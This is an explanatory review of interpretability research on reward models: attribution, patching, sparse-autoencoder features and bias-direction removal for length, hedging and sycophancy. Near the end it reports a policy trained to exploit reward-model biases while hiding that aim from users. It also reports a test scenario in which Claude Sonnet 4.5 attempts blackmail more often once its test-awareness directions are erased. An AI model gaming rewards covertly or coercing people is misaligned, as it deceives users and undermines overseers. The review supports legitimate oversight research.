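Each of ArmoRM's 19 heads has a label, such as "helpfulness", for the quality it is supposed to respond to, but the algebra of the reward can't confirm that the label is right. The heads learned from correlated ratings, so a head could predict its own ratings well while responding mostly to a different quality. Ordinary preference pairs are a poor test because the better answer is usually better in several ways. If the helpfulness head disagrees with the human choice, the head may be wrong, or the human may have chosen on other grounds. A fairer test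 would use answers that people rated separately on each quality, and pick pairs that differ in one rating and hardly at all in the others. It should also run all 19 heads on every set of pairs. If the safety head ranks pairs that differ mainly in helpfulness as well as the helpfulness head does, the labels don't separate the two qualities.

### Features that carry the response

Once researchers have pairs that isolate an attribute, they can use attribution and patching to look for the parts of the model that carry it. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is an early example of combining both kinds of evidence. It studied a reward model built on GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders that split the residual stream at each of six layers into about 32,000 features. Attribution patching, with four steps of integrated gradients,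 narrowed these down to 300 candidates. The researchers then ablated the candidates one at a time, which took roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate every feature.

One feature responded to "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's score unchanged, because the feature wasn't active on that answer. The researchers then wrote new prompts to check what the features meant. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. But features that responded to film titles and famous names had also passed the ablation test, and the researchers couldn't use them to write prompts that moved the score as expected. Ablation showed that these features affected the reward, but not what they represented.

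The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, so it could easily have missed features that decide close cases. Some of what it found might also have been found without examining the model's internals. One feature penalised web addresses, and a reader who counted them in the training data found 940 pairs with an address only in the rejected answer and 199 with one only in the preferred answer. GPT-J is also a weak model by current standards, and newer reward models may have subtler biases.

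Another option is to build a reward model in which attribution and ablation have to agree. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a Llama model off halfway through its layers, passed the last token's state through a sparse autoencoder's encoder, and trained a linear head on the resulting features:

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

Here zᵢ is a feature's activation and wᵢ its weight. Setting zᵢ to zero changes the reward by exactly −zᵢwᵢ. No later layer can compensate, so a feature's direct contribution is also its total effect. The encoder keeps only the strongest features, at most 192 of 65,536 in the largest version, so removing one before that step would let the next strongest take its place. The design did not obviously hurt performance. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that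 Nadaf studied.

This removes the disagreement between the two methods for features, but the meaning of a feature remains uncertain. GPT-4o wrote each feature's description from texts that activate it. It labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", although the texts for that feature include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who increased that weight to reward ethical responses more might also reward stock closing lines.

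In the published test, Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature. Scores rose for safe answers to safety prompts and stayed about the same elsewhere. The stability elsewhere is partly guaranteed, because an answer that doesn't activate the feature keeps exactly the same score.

### Removing a bias

Fein and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on whether removing a direction fixes a reward model. They took the mean difference between the final states of answers with and without a bias-related attribute, scaled to length 1, as a direction p. They then removed this direction from the final state h of every new answer:

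h_new = h − (p · h)p

With a linear reward head, projecting p out of h gives the same scores as leaving h alone and replacing the reward direction with w_r − (w_r · p)p. The intervention is therefore an edit to the head, and a readout predicts its effect on each score exactly. The experiment's value comes from the tests on new answers. It doesn't show which layers or components produce the bias.

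The table shows how many percentage points a model's accuracy changed when Fein and colleagues made the correct answer verbose or hedged it by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Verbosity should barely change an unbiased model's accuracy. Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, but not one large enough to make a model score a wrong answer higher.

| Reward model | Verbose, before | Verbose, after | Hedged, before | Hedged, after |
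| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |

Most of these biases shrank a lot. Correcting a preference for answers in certain positions worked less consistently. On multiple-choice maths, the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

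Reducing a reward model's bias doesn't always improve the model. DeBERTa no longer favours padding, but it now picks the correct solution about 46% of the time, whatever the solution's length. The hedging correction also weakened a useful preference in Skywork-Llama-8B. On multiple-choice maths questions that the model answers correctly, it originally always preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one, but after the correction it did so only 60% of the time.

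To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model otherwise got right. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still preferred to agree with it 24% to 63% of the time. Removing an agreement direction sometimes reduced this harmful agreement, but it also reduced helpful agreement, where the user is right and the model had been wrong. On BigBench questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's harmful agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its helpful agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. AllenAI-Llama-8B's harmful agreement fell only from 55.4% to 52.4%, while its helpful agreement fell from 78.0% to 19.6%.

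Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals. That is plausible, but their direction, like Buchan's, came from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, so this test would probably have failed even without such entanglement. A direction based on the difference between agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones might do better. The result is still a warning about Nadaf's proposal to edit the reward head to suppress concepts such as agreement, since Fein and colleagues tried almost the same thing.

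Tanwar and Atanasova found a similar overlap between helpfulness and harmlessness. In reward models trained for both objectives, they ablated the neurons that were highly active for both. Accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. As in their other experiments, part of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

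They also patched the shared neurons with activations from a model trained only for helpfulness and, separately, from one trained only for harmlessness. They scored the agreement between the two patches' effects from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). On harmlessness tasks the score was −0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, so there was little conflict. Some opposition is expected because the two source models disagree about when to refuse, so patches that transfer their preferences should have opposite effects. The results suggest that these neurons carry both preferences, which makes them a bad target for deletion, but they don't establish that the overlap is why the combined models perform poorly.

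### Other routes to the same reward

To claim that nothing else in the model rewards flattery, a researcher has to rule out every other route, including backups that are inactive until the main route is removed. Direct attribution helps because, if normalisation is handled properly, the contributions add up to the whole score gap, so the researcher can see how much of the gap comes from outside the suspected component. But it can't detect an inactive backup, which contributes nothing to the gap.

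The GPT-J experiments show how ablation can reveal that a reward model's score depends on more than the identified features. Ablating three features for "You're right" and "I stand corrected" lowered the score of the apologetic answers, but not to the level of the plain correct answer. For web addresses, even ablating the five strongest features left a gap in the scores. Parts of the apology or address that these features didn't capture must also have affected the score.

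If the gap had closed, the evidence would be better but still incomplete. The explanation would need to be tested for faithfulness and completeness, and even then the result would cover only the tested texts and attributes.

Some attributes that affect reward are unlikely to be on anyone's list of things to test. Fein and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour or penalise text that is typical of particular language models. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They also warn that correcting one bias can redirect it into another, because the unwanted features in preference data are correlated.

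### From the reward model to the policy

A test on a fixed set of answers can't cover everything a policy will produce in training. Suppose a researcher checks 300 random answers and finds none that exploit the reward model. The true rate of such answers could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence, and training would make them more common.

Fein and colleagues come closest to testing this. They generated 64 answers to each maths question and kept the highest-scoring one. With the length correction, the absolute correlation between length and score among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended prompts they fitted a new length direction instead of reusing the one from maths, so a correction may need refitting for each kind of task.

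Choosing among 64 answers applies much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, and the study did not train a policy. Benchmark accuracy is not a good substitute for that test. Correcting for length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%, but in one Skywork model, the hedging correction alone shrank the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. If developers trained a policy on the corrected rewards and kept the same penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy would have much less incentive to change. It might then flatter less simply because it had learned less.

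Reber and colleagues also say it is unclear how an effect on the reward carries over to a trained policy. Nadaf lists the obvious experiment, editing a reward model and training a policy on it, as future work. That experiment should also train a policy on the unedited model and compare the two policies after they have drifted equally far from their starting point.

Researchers can also examine the policy rather than the reward model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a policy that other researchers had trained to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and to cater to those biases while hiding this aim from users. At the start of the policy's responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens on all three kinds of prompt, including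 neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?" The Jacobian lens showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained policy.

A readout was enough to find this useful warning sign. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and they didn't erase the directions for those words to see whether the appeasing behaviour stopped. They did erase directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a different scenario, which tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 trials. This is evidence that the model's awareness of being tested had been affecting its behaviour. As with other concepts, if the lens showed no warning sign, that would be only weak evidence that the problem was absent.

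### Trust and running costs

Nadaf recommends attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims. Testing whether changing a component would change the score requires changing it, which patching does. Readouts have the advantage of describing the model as it runs in practice. A patch can understate a component's effect because of redundancy, or exaggerate it by pushing the model off-distribution, and the resulting number isn't enough to tell which has happened.

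Nadaf's Reward Lens takes about 5 seconds per preference pair. Attribution for all 695 pairs in the study would take about two hours at 10 seconds per pair, while full patching would take about two weeks at 30 minutes per pair. The time patching takes probably explains why the comparison of the two methods covered only three pairs per model.

Patching shouldn't need to be that slow. Attribution takes two runs of the model and a full patching sweep takes about 66, so we would expect patching to take about 33 times as long, rather than 180 times. Nadaf's figures work out to 28 seconds per patched component, which suggests that much of the time is overhead in the code. Training a sparse autoencoder takes even longer, at 8 to 24 hours for a single layer.

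Behavioural tests can be inexpensive too. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. It would make sense to start with a behavioural test for a suspected flattery bias, since the internal methods have nothing to explain if the reward doesn't respond to flattery. If it does, attribution can suggest which components to patch. Even at Nadaf's speed, patching five suspected components on 50 pairs would take about two hours, the same as a full sweep on four pairs. The 50 pairs would be much better evidence for a claim about those five components, though a few full sweeps would still be worthwhile to catch components that attribution missed.
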